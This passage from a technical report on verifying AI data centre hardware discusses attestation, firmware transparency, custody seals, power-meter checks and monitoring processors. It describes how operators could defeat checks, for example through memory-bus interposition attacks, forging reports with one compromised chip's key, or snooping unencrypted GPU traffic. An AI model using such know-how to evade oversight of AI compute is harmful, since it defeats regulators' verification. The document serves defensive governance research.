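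Requiring a minimum firmware version is more reliable if the hardware refuses to load older firmware. This rollback protection compares the firmware's version with a number in secure memory. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper systems from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction is useful only if the hardware enforces it, because an owner may be willing to downgrade without NVIDIA's support.

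The manufacturer can also withdraw its reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field that gives the reason when NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for a driver's reference values. The verifier should periodically recheck stored reports, because NVIDIA may revoke a certificate after a report that depends on it has passed.

All these rules cover only the flaws that somebody has found and reported.

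### Opening firmware to outsiders

Publishing firmware source gives reviewers a chance to find flaws before attackers do, but vendors differ in how much they help reviewers. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* compares Intel's TDX module, which has extensive documentation and reproducible builds, with AMD's SEV firmware, which lacked even basic documentation. An outsider can read the source of Intel's module, rebuild it and calculate the expected value without relying on the one Intel publishes. Reviewers of AMD's firmware first have to work out what the code is meant to do.

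Firmware for virtual machines is easier to open than firmware for physical servers. Speakers at FOSDEM cite Amazon's UEFI firmware as an example of a reproducible build. The launch measurement covers this firmware, so anyone who rebuilds it doesn't have to trust Amazon's reference value for that layer, but the physical server's BIOS remains closed.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute images contain the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form, a first for any Apple platform. Researchers can therefore analyse the machine code of both, but they still can't rebuild them.

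Some projects also publish the design of the root of trust, the hardware that starts the chain of measurements. OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open design that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. Outsiders can examine how an open root of trust stores its keys, measures firmware and signs reports. A manufacturer that adopts one may still keep the rest of the chip and its firmware closed.

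Hardware is the larger problem, because nobody can build their own copy of a chip to compare with the one in a server. The transparency framework paper finds no scalable way to check that hardware matches its published design. Inspectors can scan a random sample of chips. If somebody had altered one chip in a hundred, scanning 300 would find at least one altered chip with about 95 percent probability. But if an operator needs only one compromised chip, for example to sign false reports, the sample would probably miss it.

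When a manufacturer won't publish its firmware, outside experts can review it in confidence. A large customer, such as a cloud company that buys thousands of processors, is well placed to demand this because it has influence over the manufacturer and a strong interest in finding flaws. The researchers who reported the microcode flaw to AMD worked at Google, which rents out AMD-based servers. But as the transparency framework paper points out, a customer that depends on a supplier isn't fully independent of it. Reviewers should sign the digest of the exact firmware they examined, because otherwise a verifier can't tell whether their conclusions apply to the version on the server.

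### What the manufacturers don't promise

Attacks that require physical access matter most when the operator owns the server. In October 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that such attacks work on several recent generations of Intel server processors, but maintained Intel's earlier position that they are out of scope. Intel has separately stated that its memory encryption doesn't protect against them.

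AMD took the same position in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it didn't plan to provide mitigations. The flaw it published in August 2026 also requires physical access and falls outside its threat model, but AMD fixed that one as an additional layer of defence. A verifier can't count on AMD to fix every such flaw.

Another weakness of the example server is that its eight Hopper GPUs can run together in a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves traffic between them unencrypted. A reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for monitoring NVIDIA's proprietary connection is probably hard to get. That may deter an ordinary thief, but it offers little protection if the operator is a government or a company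 with its own hardware laboratory.

These exclusions are reasonable for the service the manufacturers mainly sell, which protects a customer's data on a cloud company's servers, because an attacker would have to get into a guarded building or recruit somebody who works there. But when a regulator inspects an operator's own data centre, the suspected party already controls the building. A regulator who treats attestation as proof in that case is relying on a guarantee that Intel and AMD explicitly decline to give.

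Six months before the attacks became public, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judged TEE-backed records quick to deploy but probably too weak for this case. According to the paper, they may still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They could also provide some verification between states while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware, especially if other measures make tampering easier to detect.

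### Checking hardware before it enters service

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows what such measures can look like at the start of a server's life. According to Apple, each server made with its own chips goes through these steps:

1. During manufacturing, Apple makes an inventory of the components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
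4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that belong to that server's Secure Enclave.
5. A user's device refuses to send data to any server without a valid certificate.

The images can reveal an added or replaced component, but they are less likely to reveal a change inside a chip, and Apple designs the chips itself. The outside observer makes it harder for a few employees to approve a modified server, but the process can't rule out Apple as a company deciding to do so. Apple's original description doesn't name the observer or include any of the observer's findings.

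Apple also limits the damage from a few compromised servers by having each device encrypt its request for only a small subset of the fleet. If the fleet had 10,000 servers and each device encrypted its request for 50 of them, one compromised server could decrypt at most about 0.5 percent of requests.

This second defence doesn't help a regulator much, because a regulator wants to know what software ran on every declared server, including the few that an operator might have altered for a secret job. The intake checks are more relevant, but someone other than the operator would have to run them. For the example server, NVIDIA could record images at the factory and an independent inspector could compare them with the machine on arrival.

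### Putting the servers in somebody else's custody

A simpler defense against physical attacks is to keep the operator away from the hardware. If an independent company holds the servers and the operator can reach them only over the network, the operator can't open them or attach equipment to them. This puts the operator in the same position as the dishonest remote renter described at the beginning.

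Within one country, cloud companies could act as custodians for smaller AI developers. A custodian would need to record who enters the building and who opens each server, and the verifier would have to trust the custodian not to help the operator. A cloud company that earns much of its income from one AI developer is therefore a poor choice. The largest developers run their own data centres, so a custodian would have to take control of buildings it does not own.

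Rival states may not find a single party they all accept, but they could watch the hardware together. *Technical Options* suggests adapting tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. It notes that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argues that tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker if attackers can produce many false reports with one chip's key, so inspectors would still need to track how each key is used.

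Sealing also makes repairs slower. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 servers and 2 percent need repair each month. Staff would open 100 servers a month, more than three a day, and somebody from the other side would have to watch each time. Sealing whole racks would require fewer seals, but repairing any server would then mean breaking the seal on its rack. Sealing single chips would leave the rest of the server accessible, but the data leaving each chip would need encryption.

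A stronger enclosure can respond to tampering by destroying its keys or disabling the chip. Banks and other organisations have used small security devices with such enclosures for decades. *Technical Options* reports that only four devices had the highest rating in the US FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware in April 2025, and that it is unclear how well they would resist attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat than these devices.

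Custody has to begin before the operator has a chance to extract a key. If an operator kept a server for a year and then handed it over, the seals would show only that nobody had opened it since the handover. The verifier would need an unbroken custody record from the factory onwards, or a new key that the operator could never have seen.

### Evidence from outside the chip

A verifier can also look for evidence that would remain trustworthy if one manufacturer's keys were compromised. Apple already requires attestation from two vendors' hardware for sensitive components on Google's servers. An operator with physical access to both vendors' hardware could attack both, but this would take more work and leave more traces.

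An inspector can use a power meter to check whether the operator's records are complete. Suppose the example server draws 10 kilowatts under full load and 3 when idle, and the records account for 500 hours of work in a 720-hour month. The expected consumption is 500 × 10 + 220 × 3 = 5,660 kilowatt-hours. If the meter shows 7,200, the server worked at full load all month, and the operator has to explain the other 220 hours. The readings can't distinguish vLLM 0.24.0 from a modified copy, so they don't verify which software ran. The meter also has to be the inspector's own, because readings from the management controller would depend on closed firmware.

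Network sensors can test whether a supposedly separate inference server exchanged large amounts of data with other servers, as it would during a big training run. *Technical Options* recommends using several independent sources, since an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

Recomputation on the verifier's own machine doesn't depend on the operator's chip, but it may still depend on the same closed code. If both sides use the same cuBLAS file, a hidden flaw in its arithmetic would affect both results, so they would still match. An emulator on an ordinary processor avoids this problem for the operations it covers.

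In the longer run, *Technical Options* proposes a separate monitoring processor with an open design, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. A server could have three such processors from different companies and act on the majority's result, which would reduce dependence on any one manufacturer. Building the monitor directly into AI chips would give the best security but take the longest. The paper estimates 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the new chips replace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. If manufacturers started in October 2026, they would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a monitor to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker might be able to disconnect it more easily.
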